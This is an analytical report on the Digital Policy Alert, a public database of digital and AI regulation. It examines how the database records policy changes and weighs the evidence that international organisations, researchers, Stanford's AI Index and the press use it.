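# Who Uses the Digital Policy Alert: Its Uptake Among Policymakers, Researchers and Journalists

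## What the Digital Policy Alert records and how its use can be measured

The Digital Policy Alert is a public database of laws, regulations, official guidance and enforcement actions that affect the digital economy, including rules on artificial intelligence. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a non-profit foundation in Switzerland, launched it in April 2021 and still runs it. The name refers to both the database and the team that maintains it. Anyone can search the database online through its Activity Tracker page. The team builds it for policymakers, companies, lawyers, researchers and journalists, and says that several of these groups use it regularly. Testing that claim requires knowing what the database contains, what it costs to use, and what traces its users leave.

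### Origins and funding

Simon Evenett, then a professor of international trade at the University of St.Gallen, and Johannes Fritz, the endowment's chief executive, argued for such a database shortly before its launch, in *Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade* (2021). They complained that governments were writing rules for data, platforms and digital taxes with little means of comparing them with other governments' rules. They blamed incentives for the lack of comparable information. Scholars gain little from years spent collecting laws, officials at international organisations earn more credit for quick results, and many governments withhold cooperation from the few organisations that try to collect the information. The paper lists ten uses for a proper "mapping" of digital rules, including finding gaps in national law, spotting better practice abroad and preparing provisions for trade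 agreements.

After six months of operation, the founders wrote in the World Economic Forum's *How to improve digital economy regulation through increased transparency* that no international organisation systematically tracked changes in laws, regulations and enforcement in this field. The claim is narrow, and the founders had an interest in finding a gap that their own product would fill. Their earlier paper had named two exceptions to the general neglect. One was the OECD's index of restrictions on digital services trade. The other, a project of the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, held over 1,700 policy interventions from 64 jurisdictions by December 2017. But both projects collected trade restrictions in order to score countries, rather than keeping a running record of new rules and enforcement.

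The endowment is slightly older than the tracker. Evenett, the university and the Max Schmidheiny Foundation created it on 25 November 2020, according to the University of St.Gallen's *New Foundation created to take forward the work* (2020). Its first purpose was to house the Global Trade Alert, an older database of trade measures with a separate reputation. Nobody may withdraw profits or surpluses under the endowment's rules.

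Only some information about the funding is public. The Max Schmidheiny Foundation gave the St.Gallen Endowment initial funding. The Hinrich Foundation, which promotes global trade, commissioned the tracker's first long report with the endowment, and its foreword to that report includes the phrase "rallying against increasing regulation in the digital domain". The endowment takes donations through its website and keeps donor information confidential unless someone requests disclosure. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether an organisation that praises the tracker also helps to pay for it.

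### From an official source to a record

The 2024 California law AB-2885 shows how the process works. It changes the definition of artificial intelligence in several of the state's legal codes.

Each entry starts from an official source, such as a legislature's page for a bill. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) describes a workflow that combines software with human judgement and classifies entries by which authority acted and what the rule does. In the Digital Policy Alert entry *Artificial Intelligence Bill (AB-2885)*, analysts recorded the United States as the jurisdiction, "subnational" as the level, and both the legislature and the executive as the branches involved. They recorded "design and testing standards" as the policy area, "Artificial Intelligence authority governance" as the policy instrument, and the development of machine learning and AI as the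 regulated economic activity.

Evenett and Fritz (2022) explain in *Emergent Digital Fragmentation* that each entry then passes a two-step check before publication. Digital Policy Alert also states on its website that its staff personally review each new regulation. Both accounts come from the Digital Policy Alert team.

After publication the analysts add to the record whenever the law moves. AB-2885 has five dated entries:

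- 15 February 2024: introduction in the lower chamber
- 16 May 2024: passage by that chamber
- 31 August 2024: adoption by the full legislature
- 28 September 2024: the governor's signature
- 1 January 2025: entry into force

Each entry has its own source link and labels for the action and the body that took it. The entry for the bill's introduction has the label "adoption", which is evidently a mistake, since the first vote came three months later.

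The whole AB-2885 record is one policy change, which the team also calls an intervention. A policy change is a law, rule, guideline, investigation or similar act that the team follows as a single record. Each of the five dated steps is an event belonging to that policy change. The same relation appears in the heading above one filtered set of search results in Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*, which reads "17 events advancing 4 policy or regulatory changes".

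A policy change is not the same thing as a law, however. The team splits a large statute by the kind of obligation it contains, and the European Union's AI Act appears as at least three policy changes:

- Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including design requirements for providers of general purpose AI models* sits under authorisation, registration and licensing, and has 14 events.
- Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance provisions* sits under design and testing standards, and has 10.
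- Digital Policy Alert's *Passed AI Act including quality of service requirements for "high-risk" AI systems* sits under consumer protection, and has 9.

The three records list 33 events in total, on only 14 different dates. The first eight steps, from the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 to the Act's formal entry into force on 1 August 2024, appear in all three. The longest record also includes obligations due to start in December 2027 and August 2028. Splitting the Act this way helps a lawyer find every rule on, say, consumer protection, but it also means that a count of policy changes will exceed a count of laws.

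"Development" is a looser term. The team uses it for published totals of AI rules, but Fritz and Giardini's outline of the handbook lists only interventions and events as the units of analysis. The founders' 2021 article includes "almost 300 developments" in data governance in a total of more than 700 policy changes, so there the two terms mean the same thing. In their 2022 report, Evenett and Fritz use the term more broadly, for a total of more than 15,000 "policy and regulatory developments" that includes trade measures from the Global Trade Alert. A total given in developments probably counts policy changes, unless the surrounding text indicates events.

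### Growth in coverage

The founders' figure of more than 700 covered changes that governments in the G20 countries and Europe had proposed during 2021, across nine areas of law. By June 2022 the database, which reaches back to 1 January 2020, held more than 1,700. The University of Zurich's *The Digital Policy Alert* gave over 3,800 in 2023. In July 2025 the tracker's associate director told a meeting at UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) that the team had recently passed 10,000 interventions (slides in Giardini 2025, *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*). Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, has the most exact figures. Its entry *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker*, last modified on 30 April 2026, gives 12,806 policy changes and 23,243 events.

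Those two numbers give an average of about 1.8 events per policy change. AB-2885 has five, so its record is unusually full, and many others must contain only one event, such as the opening of an investigation.

The team is less careful about units in its publicity. In an email to subscribers, Digital Policy Alert (2026) advertised a database of more than 23,000 "interventions", which matches the number of events and is nearly double the number of policy changes. On an undated page offering automated access to the data, it claims over 16,000 policy changes, which matches neither count in the directory.

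The tracker's geographic coverage has also grown. In 2022 it covered the G20, the European Union and its member states, and Switzerland. By February 2025 the team had added Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda, Kenya, Ethiopia, Egypt, Morocco and Algeria, and the tracker covered more than 50 markets. Giardini also listed six Southeast Asian countries. In early November 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, by two of the tracker's staff (Buza and Taha, 2026), put the number at over 60 jurisdictions. The number of records has therefore risen partly because the tracker covers more places, not only because governments have been more active.

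### Access and price

Most people access the data through the Activity Tracker, where they can filter by jurisdiction, policy area, economic activity, branch of government, type of event and level of government. The site charts the results, and users can download the underlying figures as Excel or CSV files. They can also download the full dataset or sign up for email alerts on subjects they choose. The team also writes summaries of single countries, called "Digital Digests", and groups related records into "threads".

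Digital Policy Alert also has two newer tools. The first, Clairk, lets users search the text of a law, compare its successive versions with coloured highlighting, and read it beside related guidance and enforcement cases. It includes a chatbot that works from official documents. The second uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI assistants to outside databases. A user of Anthropic's assistant Claude can type a question in ordinary language and receive an answer built from the tracker's records, with links to the official documents.

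The Digital Policy Alert's content has a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. The licence lets anyone copy, adapt and republish the content, commercially or not, if they give credit.

As of November 2026 the core service is free. Buza and Taha describe the full dataset as open to search and download and the alerts as free of charge, and the team describes Clairk as free too. Only the price of the link to AI assistants is uncertain. Digital Policy Alert announced the link to subscribers as free during a test period, with professional subscriptions and enterprise licences to follow in April 2026. The November roundup lists the link as available but gives no price, so it is unclear whether the paid plans have started.

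### Five grades of evidence for uptake

Use is hard to observe because access is free. A ministry official can download the data, compare the rules of six countries and leave no public trace. The licence requires credit only from people who share the material or something they have made from it. Subscriber and download figures would measure reach more directly, but only the team can collect them. The public evidence falls into five grades, from weakest to strongest: the organisation's own statements, staff-written output, outside citations, data use, and decisions traceable to the data.

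The organisation claims on its website that international organisations, domestic regulators and companies regularly use its evidence. The team is in a good position to know, since it can see its subscribers and correspondence. But it also seeks donations and plans to sell subscriptions, which gives it a reason to overstate its audience. The claim is a useful lead, but without named users or occasions it cannot establish that any particular body used the data.

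Staff-written output means articles, reports and talks by the tracker's own people, whoever publishes them. An editor or organiser has judged the work worth an audience, which is some evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone in the audience opened the database. The hosts also keep some distance from the work, since the World Economic Forum article and the cover sheet of the UNCTAD talk both state that the views are the author's own.

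Such output is easy to mistake for outside interest. The UNCTAD cover sheet lists Giardini's affiliation as the University of Zurich and does not mention the post at the tracker. The Zurich web page that recommends the database lists Giardini as the contact. The founders wrote *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*, but it was published by CEPR Press, the publishing arm of a network of economists. Classifying this material correctly requires checking whether its authors work for the team, as well as who published it.

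An outside citation, one by an author with no tie to the team, shows that the author knew of the tracker or one of its reports and thought it respectable enough to name. The citation may be only a link in a list of resources, or a reference to the founders' argument about fragmentation by a writer who never looked at a record. Raw search totals also do not separate outside citations from the team's own papers. Evenett and Fritz reported that about 2,860 entries in Google Scholar mentioned the Global Trade Alert by June 2022, but that figure is for the older database.

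Data use means that outsiders take records or counts from the database as evidence for their own findings. This takes more trust than citing the database in a footnote, because part of their work then depends on the data. Good examples include the download date, the filters and the unit of counting. The unit matters because the AI Act counts as one statute but at least three policy changes. Data use does not prove that the records are complete or correct, since a researcher can rely on a flawed source in good faith. It also does not show that anybody acted on the findings.

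The strongest evidence of use would be a decision traced to the data. A regulator might record in an impact assessment, a consultation paper or committee minutes that a comparison from the tracker changed its proposal. Most of the ten uses that the founders listed in 2021 concern such decisions, so this evidence would also show the tracker serving its intended purpose. Even a documented case needs care, because officials sometimes cite evidence for a choice they have already made, and one decision does not show regular use. The lack of such a document is weaker evidence against use than it may seem, since people who draft laws seldom list everything they consulted.

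## Use by international organisations and governments

Digital Policy Alert says on its website that international organisations and domestic regulators use it regularly, but it does not name any of them. Documents from the most likely users partly support this claim. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lists the team's research in two reports and relies on it for a substantive point in one. The OECD and the World Bank have run similar projects of their own, and their published descriptions do not mention the tracker. Use by national governments remains unconfirmed.

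### Praise that belongs to the Global Trade Alert

Some of the most impressive endorsements connected with the St.Gallen Endowment are for its older database, the Global Trade Alert. The University of St.Gallen's *29th Global Trade Alert* (2022), a press release, quotes a 2016 statement by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that this database had the "most comprehensive coverage" of measures that restrict or liberalise trade. That statement predates the Digital Policy Alert by five years. The university also names G20 summits, the WTO, industry associations and governments as users of the Global Trade Alert.

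The Global Trade Alert and the Digital Policy Alert are harder to tell apart because they published a joint report in 2022, *Emergent Digital Fragmentation*. It was the Global Trade Alert's 29th report and the Digital Policy Alert's first, according to its foreword. The University of St.Gallen says the report draws on 3,000 records of regulatory developments and over 12,000 records of commercial policy measures. About four-fifths of the evidence is therefore of the kind the Global Trade Alert collects, and someone who cites the report may have no interest in digital regulation. The team's 2024 study of AI rules also appeared on the Global Trade Alert's website. A citation counts as evidence of the Digital Policy Alert's uptake only if it refers to that tracker's own records or research.

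### The OECD

The clearest link between the tracker and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is the team's use of the OECD's AI principles. The OECD adopted these deliberately broad principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The team used them as a common scale for comparing much more detailed national rules.

Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, describe the method. The team took eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions: the United States, China, the EU, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Argentina. Going paragraph by paragraph, they labelled every provision with the requirement it imposes, such as putting a watermark on AI-generated content. They then assigned each type of requirement to one of the five OECD principles and worked out each principle's share of a jurisdiction's requirements:

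- **Accountability:** over 40 percent of the requirements in the EU's AI Act and over 30 percent in the United States.
- **Human rights and fairness:** over 30 percent in China, the highest share anywhere.
- **Robustness and safety:** about 20 percent across the jurisdictions.
- **Transparency and explainability:** over 25 percent outside the three largest economic powers.
- **Inclusive growth:** slightly over 10 percent in the United States, and less elsewhere.

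A companion article, *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024), counts 74 types of requirement, which the seven jurisdictions applied 744 times. Only three types appeared in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of technical documentation. Over a third appeared in just one or two. Governments that agree on a principle can still write very different rules. To prevent discrimination, for example, some give people a right to contest an AI system's output, while others prohibit discriminatory systems.

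The percentages give every requirement equal weight, so ten minor reporting duties would count for more than one outright ban. Assigning each requirement to a single principle also takes judgement, since a duty to disclose technical documentation could serve both transparency and accountability. The principle with the largest share of requirements may not be the one a government cares about most.

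The OECD later carried out a similar exercise. *A mapping tool for digital regulatory frameworks* (Sarliève, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps governments find gaps in how they regulate digital technologies, and tests it on thirteen national or EU-level efforts to regulate AI. The abstract does not mention the Digital Policy Alert, but this is only weak evidence that the paper did not use it, since abstracts seldom name sources.

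The OECD's *Regulating for the future*, a chapter of its 2025 regulatory outlook, gives a fuller account of what is apparently the same project, when its sample had fourteen proposals. The OECD based its framework on its own standards and principles and on country practices. The chapter refers readers to OECD.AI, the OECD's own observatory, for a wider view of AI policy. The observatory then listed over 1,000 policies and strategies from 70 jurisdictions. The account of the project cites no work by the Digital Policy Alert team.

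The conclusions differ too. The OECD found that governments were converging on flexible frameworks, with binding rules for high-risk AI and lighter or voluntary ones for the rest, whereas Fritz and Giardini emphasised divergence. Both can be right, because laws with the same overall design may contain different duties. But if OECD staff had relied on the team's study, they would have had reason to discuss this contrast, and they do not mention it in their account. The evidence shows that the tracker's team has borrowed from the OECD, but does not establish that the OECD has borrowed from the team.

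### The World Trade Organization

The best evidence of use by an international organisation is in *Trading with Intelligence*, a 2024 report on AI and trade by the WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. In one chapter, the Secretariat warns that countries are regulating AI in incompatible ways. It summarises the eleven-rulebook study's finding that governments have different priorities, impose different requirements in pursuit of the same priority, and give the same requirement a different scope. The Secretariat uses this finding to support its statement that the variety of national initiatives "may lead to unintended fragmentation", and cites no other source in that paragraph.

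On the next page the Secretariat cites Fritz and Giardini again, this time for the claim that fragmentation can reduce trade, productivity gains and innovation. The citation is less persuasive here, because comparing legal texts can show that rules differ, but estimating the resulting harm requires economic evidence. The Secretariat gives no figure for AI rules. For restrictions on data flows, the same chapter cites a joint OECD and WTO estimate that real GDP would fall by more than 1 percent if the world's data regimes split into blocs.

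The two citations probably refer to the same work. The first passage cites "Fritz et al." and the second cites "Fritz and Giardini", but the bibliography has only one entry by Fritz, the 2024 Digital Policy Alert working paper *Emerging Contours of AI Governance and the Three Layers of Regulatory Heterogeneity*.

This is a substantial outside citation but not a use of data, because the Secretariat repeated a conclusion and took no records or counts from the database. The study's own results came from labelling the texts of eleven rulebooks, not from counting policy changes. For numbers in the same chapter, the WTO used OECD researchers' count of 96 data localisation measures (rules that data must stay in a country) and UNCTAD's count of 137 jurisdictions with data protection laws.

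The Secretariat also consulted Fritz directly. After a literature review, it asked scholars of trade and AI what challenges AI poses to WTO rules and how member governments could keep those rules suitable. Ten people replied, including Fritz, whose affiliation is listed as the Digital Policy Alert, and the Secretariat used their answers in a section on scholars' views. It evidently valued Fritz's expertise as head of the tracker, but he could have answered without anyone consulting the database. The WTO authors also had some contact with the team through this exchange, which may have made the citations more likely.

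In May 2025 the WTO submitted the report to a meeting of trade ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Jeju, South Korea. The team's findings are a short passage in the report, which is more than 100 pages long. The purpose stated on the cover sheet is "information", so the submission does not show that any minister used the findings. The report also does not commit the WTO's member governments, since the Secretariat published it under its own responsibility.

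A year later, the WTO's main annual study, *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), was also about AI and listed the same working paper by the team in its bibliography. The bibliography also includes an IMF publication on industrial policy by Evenett and three co-authors, but that publication is unrelated to the tracker.

The 2025 report also contains a clear case of data use, of a rival database. WTO economists built an index of how open 108 economies are to AI-related trade. Each economy gets a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more restrictions. The score is the average of three parts:

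- restrictions on trade in services that matter for AI
- barriers to trade in AI-related goods
- restrictions on moving data across borders

The economists used the Digital Trade Integration database, which Martina Ferracane and colleagues compile at the European University Institute, for the whole data part of the index and for two components that make up half of the goods part. Each part counts for a third of the index, so this one outside database supplies half of the total weight. The WTO thanks Ferracane by name for sharing the data, along with the providers of datasets on industrial policy and on intellectual property rules for AI, but does not list the Digital Policy Alert among them.

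The choice does not necessarily reflect on the tracker's quality. For restrictions on hardware, the economists say they preferred Ferracane's database even to the WTO's own because it had slightly broader coverage and a structure better suited to an index. The same criteria would probably have ruled out the Digital Policy Alert, which covered a little over 50 jurisdictions in 2025 and records changes made since 2020. An index of 108 economies needs comparable information on all the rules in force, including those that governments adopted long before 2020.

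### The World Bank and UNCTAD

The World Bank has also collected its own data on the laws that countries need for digital trade. Its article *Unlocking digital trade* introduces the database, which covers 121 economies, 95 of them developing, and holds more than 13,000 data points on over 5,200 legal provisions. The Digital Policy Alert covers many of the same subjects, including data protection, cybersecurity, consumer rights, the liability of online platforms and early safeguards for AI. The bank says it drew the data from national laws, regulations and policy frameworks, and the article does not mention the tracker.

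The World Bank calls its database the first global initiative to map the regulatory foundations of digital trade systematically, and Digital Policy Alert calls itself the world's first public and independent repository of policy changes affecting the digital economy. Both claims can be true, because the bank's database records the law as it stands and Digital Policy Alert records changes to it. The bank does not present its database as building on Digital Policy Alert. It had a practical reason to start afresh, because most of the 121 economies in its database are developing countries, while Digital Policy Alert began with the G20 and Europe.

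The tracker's known link with UNCTAD is a July 2025 talk in Geneva, where its associate director, Giardini, presented the database to the Research Partnership Platform, an UNCTAD network for research on competition and consumer protection. Slides based on the tracker's records charted which governments were most active in each field and which kinds of rule they used. For consumer protection, for example, they showed activity in the United States, South Korea, the EU, Australia and China, with digital payments, e-commerce and social media as the main targets. Giardini argued that similar trends on several continents gave governments a chance to make their rules compatible.

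The charts show how competition and consumer authorities could use the database, but the database's own staff wrote the talk, so it cannot count as use by UNCTAD.

### Governments and regulators

The tracker's website cites no consultation paper, impact assessment or parliamentary briefing to support its claim about domestic regulators. The claim is therefore unconfirmed but not refuted, since relevant papers could come from dozens of jurisdictions and be written in many languages, and officials can use the database without creating a public record.

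The Digital Policy Alert team writes with governments in mind. Its list of publications describes a quarterly roundup on online safety as support for policymakers that shows which authorities are tackling which part of the problem. A report from April 2026 analyses the US Trade Representative's annual survey of foreign trade barriers and the digital commitments in US tariff deals. That report depends on government documents, much as the 2024 study depended on the OECD's principles.

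Two studies of Swiss platform regulation, which the team published in German on 15 December 2025, come closest to a specific law-making project. One examines which services the Swiss rules should cover. The other examines users' rights when platforms remove or restrict content, and the duties platforms would have. Both draw on the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Officials face practical questions like these when they draft a law.

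The Digital Policy Alert list gives the studies' titles, subtitles and date but no client, so it is unclear who commissioned them, if anyone did. If a Swiss federal office commissioned them, a government sought the team's help. If a platform company or a campaign group did, the studies were part of the lobbying over the law. If the team wrote them on its own initiative, they were an unsolicited contribution to the debate. It is also unclear whether Swiss officials used them, so for now the studies count as staff-written output.

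Even if a government had commissioned a comparison of Swiss rules with the Digital Services Act, that would be better evidence of demand for the team's legal expertise than for its database, because such a comparison mainly requires a close reading of two legal texts. The database would be more useful to an official who wanted to know how dozens of countries had handled the same question.

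## Use in academic research and the press

Researchers' use of the Digital Policy Alert is easier to trace than officials' use, because researchers have to name their sources. The most prominent outside work that depends on the tracker is Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of AI. Its 2026 edition takes its international count of AI laws from the tracker's team, but the count was produced through a partnership, using a purpose-built search rather than the public database. In the press, the tracker's best-documented presence is a monthly column that its own staff write.

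### The team's own scholarship

The team's main academic publication is *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination* (Evenett, Fritz and Giardini, 2023), an essay in an international law symposium published by Cambridge University Press for the American Society of International Law. The essay argues that differences between countries' rules can discourage digital trade even if every country treats domestic and foreign firms alike.

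Some policies split the digital economy on purpose, such as requirements to keep data inside a country or to buy from local suppliers. Trade law already has tools for these. It is less well prepared for two governments that both want to protect personal data but write such different rules that a lawful way of collecting data in one country is illegal in the other. Digital firms can leave a market more cheaply than traditional firms, so differences of this sort may drive them out or stop them from entering. The essay gives three reasons why they might go:

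- Compliance costs multiply with each new set of rules. British officials estimated that the content moderation duties in the Online Safety Bill would cost the largest and riskiest platforms 7.5 percent of turnover, and other platforms 1.9 percent.
- A rule can threaten the way a firm makes money. Providers of virtual private networks announced that they would shut down their servers in India because of new cybersecurity rules.
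- Firms may not know what the law requires. After the EU's top court ruled on transfers of personal data to the United States, Meta threatened to leave the European market.

The WTO's two main principles of non-discrimination do little to prevent conflicts between countries' digital laws. They require a government to treat all its trading partners equally and to treat foreign and domestic suppliers equally. A government that applies one strict privacy law to everybody satisfies both, however much that law differs from its neighbour's. Recent digital trade agreements mostly repeat the same principles. Evenett and colleagues therefore propose extending to digital services some ideas from the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which encourages governments to follow international standards and recognise each other's rules. Their aim is to keep national laws from conflicting without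 making them identical.

The tracker's data play a small part in this argument. One sentence cites the Activity Tracker in a footnote for a count of more than 2,500 policy developments between 2020 and 2022. The count measures how active governments were, but not whether their rules differed, since many could have been near copies of each other, or whether any firm left a market because of them. Another footnote cites an article by Fritz and an OECD paper on the growing number of policies that deliberately split the market. The rest of the argument consists of legal reasoning and examples of individual companies, which don't depend on the database. The team's 2024 comparison of eleven AI rulebooks later provided direct evidence that rules differ, but it didn't measure the effect on trade.

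### Stanford's AI Index

*Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses Digital Policy Alert data to count the AI-related laws that G20 countries passed between 2016 and 2025. The United States passed 25, South Korea 17, France and Japan 10 each, and Italy 9. The annual total for the G20 rose from none in 2016 to 11 in 2025. The chapter relies on this data for its country ranking, its trend over time and its conclusion that AI lawmaking is growing unevenly.

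The appendix to the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), explains that the AI Index "partnered with" the Digital Policy Alert and used its automated system for finding laws. The system works in four stages:

1. An AI agent browses a fixed list of legislative websites and searches them for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" in the local language.
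2. Google's Gemini model reads each document, decides whether it is AI legislation, and discards the irrelevant ones.
3. In a second reading, the model records details such as the sectors that the law affects, the responsible agencies and whether the law is in force or only a proposal. It also records the law's number and title, which help to remove duplicates.
4. In a final reading, it extracts the passages that justify the classification.

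The AI Index team then checked every law on the list by hand. This check can remove laws that don't belong, but it can't add any that the browsing agent missed.

The Stanford count is a separate dataset from the public Activity Tracker. It begins in 2016, while the tracker reaches back only to 2020. It includes only enacted legislation and counts each law once, whereas the tracker's analysts also follow proposals before they become law and divide a large statute into several policy changes. A reader therefore could not reproduce the figures by filtering the tracker. The figures are stronger evidence of demand for the team's skill at finding laws than of use of its public database.

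Stanford HAI lists Johannes Fritz, the tracker's managing director, among the contributors to the policy chapter, so the use was not independent either. The partnership is still a real endorsement, because the AI Index team changed its method for this edition, warned readers that the numbers might not match the previous year's, and put the tracker's name under its charts.

The count includes only laws that legislatures have passed, not rules that government agencies issue, so a country that governs AI mainly through agencies will look inactive. China has only one law in the count, although Fritz and Giardini credit it with three regulations on specific AI technologies in the online magazine ProMarket. The figure of 25 for the United States must also leave out most state laws, since a separate search by the AI Index team found that the states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025 alone. Stanford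 HAI itself warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

In April 2026, Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts on global problems, brought the figures to a wider audience with *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). The site credits "Digital Policy Alert via AI Index Report (2026)". Because it took the data from Stanford's report, the chart adds to the tracker's reach but is not a separate case of data use.

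### A rival's assessment

In *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices*, Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler (2025) name the Digital Policy Alert and the OECD's database of restrictions on digital services trade as the two projects closest in focus to their own, the Digital Trade Integration database. WTO economists preferred that database for their index of openness to AI trade.

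One paper calls the Digital Policy Alert's coverage extensive but lists three drawbacks. More than three-quarters of its data concerns the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU's 27 member states. Its format doesn't allow a direct comparison of countries on a given point. And it doesn't indicate whether a policy is likely to help or hinder digital trade. The paper's own database sorts more than 6,600 measures from 146 countries under 65 common indicators and labels each measure as restrictive or enabling.

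None of the paper's findings depend on the tracker. The count of restrictive measures, for example, which puts China first with 110 and India second with 82, comes from the rival database. That database's researchers used other "regulatory databases" as leads to relevant laws, and the tracker could have been one of them, but the paper doesn't name them. The discussion of the tracker is an outside citation. It is well informed, since Ferracane and colleagues had evidently looked at how the tracker's records are spread across countries, but they also had a reason to stress its weaknesses, because the passage explains why their own database is needed.

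Their November 2025 paper puts the tracker's total at over 32,400 events, yet the Civic Tech Field Guide gave only 23,243 in April 2026. They also place all 27 EU member states among the 30 countries with the most events, which would put Malta ahead of China or India. Both oddities would make sense if their total counted each EU-wide event once for every member state. The database would then be less heavily weighted towards Europe than the three-quarters figure suggests.

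### Why citation counts mislead

Ferracane and colleagues shorten the tracker's name to "DPA", but searching for those initials is almost useless. In writing about privacy law, which often overlaps with digital policy, they usually mean "data protection authority".

Searching for the full name avoids that confusion but misses other uses. Every record links to an official source, so a researcher who finds a South Korean bill through the tracker can cite the South Korean parliament without mentioning the tracker. That is good scholarly practice, but it hides the tracker's contribution. Citations of the AI Index can hide it too. The recommended citation names 23 people, none of them from the tracker's team, so anyone who uses it when quoting the count of AI laws will credit only Stanford.

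Other errors push the total up. The 2023 essay contains two references to the team's own work, which a search engine would count. Removing self-citations means checking authors' names as well as their affiliations, because Fritz and Giardini, listed as directors in Digital Policy Alert's *Our Story*, have also used university affiliations. Secondary use can inflate the total too, as when Stanford and Our World in Data both publish the same figures.

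A raw citation count could therefore be too high or too low. The only reliable method is to read each citation and identify what the author took from the tracker.

### Staff articles in the press

From the start, the founders presented the tracker as a source of stories the media were missing. In their 2021 article for the World Economic Forum, they wrote that competition cases against large technology firms, international tax talks and China's crackdown on its own technology sector were getting the headlines, but they had recorded about twice as many developments in content regulation and intellectual property as in tax.

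The team now publishes a monthly Global Digital Policy Roundup in Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and public policy. The series goes back to at least 8 November 2024, when Giardini and Buza's roundup for October appeared. The tracker's list of publications includes an edition for every month from November 2025 to March 2026.

Each edition covers content moderation, AI, competition and data governance. In the October 2026 edition, Buza and Taha report on the European Commission's consultation on procedures for enforcing the AI Act, Italy's choice of authorities to apply the Act, and China's proposal to add 23 AI technologies to its export controls. Every finding links to a database record, which links to the official document. A journalist can therefore check a claim in two clicks and find earlier steps in the same policy change along the way.

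The Digital Policy Alert discloses in an opening note that it produces the column, and gives a staff member's email address. It also uses the introduction to advertise its dataset, alerts and AI tools. On its website, the team says that the series "informs decisionmakers in the United States" about the other G20 countries. Those are the readers it wants, but without figures for page views or clicks through to the database, outsiders cannot tell how many American decision-makers read the column. The series does show that an outside editor has found the team's work worth publishing for two years, which is more than a single guest article would show.

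Fritz and Giardini wrote a guest article, probably in 2024, for ProMarket, which is based at the University of Chicago's business school. They report more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers within a year, and use the eleven-rulebook study to argue that governments agree on principles but not on details. Their main example compares China with the EU. Both prohibit some forms of discrimination by AI systems, but China also requires content moderation in the name of fairness, while the EU requires human oversight. Fairness accounts for 15 percent of the EU's requirements, less than half of China's share.

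The article applies the 2023 essay's argument to AI. Fritz and Giardini cite Meta's delayed launch of AI tools in the EU, OpenAI's exit from China, and Apple's removal of generative AI apps from its Chinese store as signs that the market is already splitting. The article takes its count of developments from the database and bases its comparison of rulebooks on a close reading of them. The link between differences in national rules and company decisions is weaker, because a firm may leave a country for political or commercial reasons that have little to do with those differences.

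The tracker's staff wrote both the column and the ProMarket article, so neither shows whether reporters at established news organisations quote its figures or interview its staff about AI rules, which remains unknown. News coverage would also be hard to count, because a reporter who picks up a story from the roundup may cite only the government document, and one who uses the AI Index count will probably attribute it to Stanford.

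### Reuse by other projects

Two smaller projects may also draw on the tracker. The first is *The Year of the Teeth*, a January 2026 review of data protection in Africa. Its theme is that African governments spent the previous decade adopting privacy laws and began to enforce them seriously in 2025. According to the Digital Policy Alert's website, the review "includes insights" from the tracker. The database suits the subject because it tracks enforcement as well as legislation and covered eight African countries by early 2025.

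The website lists the review among the team's own pieces without naming its authors. If outsiders wrote it using records from the database, it is an example of the data being used in a region where the tracker's coverage is new. If the team wrote or co-wrote it, it belongs with the staff-written output. The description of the tracker as "an independent monitor" doesn't prove that outsiders wrote the review, because the team describes itself similarly in Tech Policy Press.

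The second is the Tech Policy Tracker, a public spreadsheet of technology laws and proposals, last updated in January 2025. Two of its sheets are titled "Translating Policy Types (DPA)" and "Translating Issue Tags (DPA)". The spreadsheet doesn't define "DPA", but it more likely stands for "Digital Policy Alert" than "data protection authority". The tracker sorts its records by policy area and instrument, and a data protection authority would have little reason to supply a general set of policy types. Another sheet title has "epic" in brackets, apparently the name of a source, which suggests that "DPA" is one too.

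If that reading is right, the spreadsheet's makers wanted to match their categories to the tracker's, perhaps to import its records or only to keep the two projects compatible. Borrowing the classification would be a sign of the tracker's influence, but it would count as data use only if they also imported the records.

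## Limits of the data and comparison with OECD.AI and the IAPP

Gaps in the Digital Policy Alert's records affect any work that relies on them. The team's latest study of AI rules, *The Fabric of AI Governance* (November 2026), contains totals that are easy to misread. Some of the same laws are covered in different ways by two other public trackers, one run by the OECD as part of its observatory, OECD.AI, and the other by the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance.

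### What the November 2026 totals count

The team counts 1,756 AI developments since January 2020:

- 821 (47 percent) were under deliberation.
- 759 (43 percent) were adopted or in force.
- 176 (10 percent) were concluded or rejected.

Nearly half of the 1,756 were therefore still proposals or pending matters. Authorities had adopted fewer than half, so calling the total "1,756 AI rules" would overstate how many had been adopted.

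The total of 759 measures how much official activity the Digital Policy Alert team recorded, so it is a poor guide to how many AI laws exist or how strict they are. A major statute, a voluntary guideline and a bill with no prospect of passing can each add one to the count. The team also files parts of one statute as separate policy changes and includes enforcement cases in its AI totals. The database lists a Council of Europe recommendation on online safety from April 2026 as "adopted", although such recommendations are not binding.

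The United States accounts for 520 developments, or 30 percent of the total, with 276 at the federal level and 244 from the states. Excluding the state records from the data would lower the US share to 18 percent, so the US lead partly reflects the country's many legislatures.

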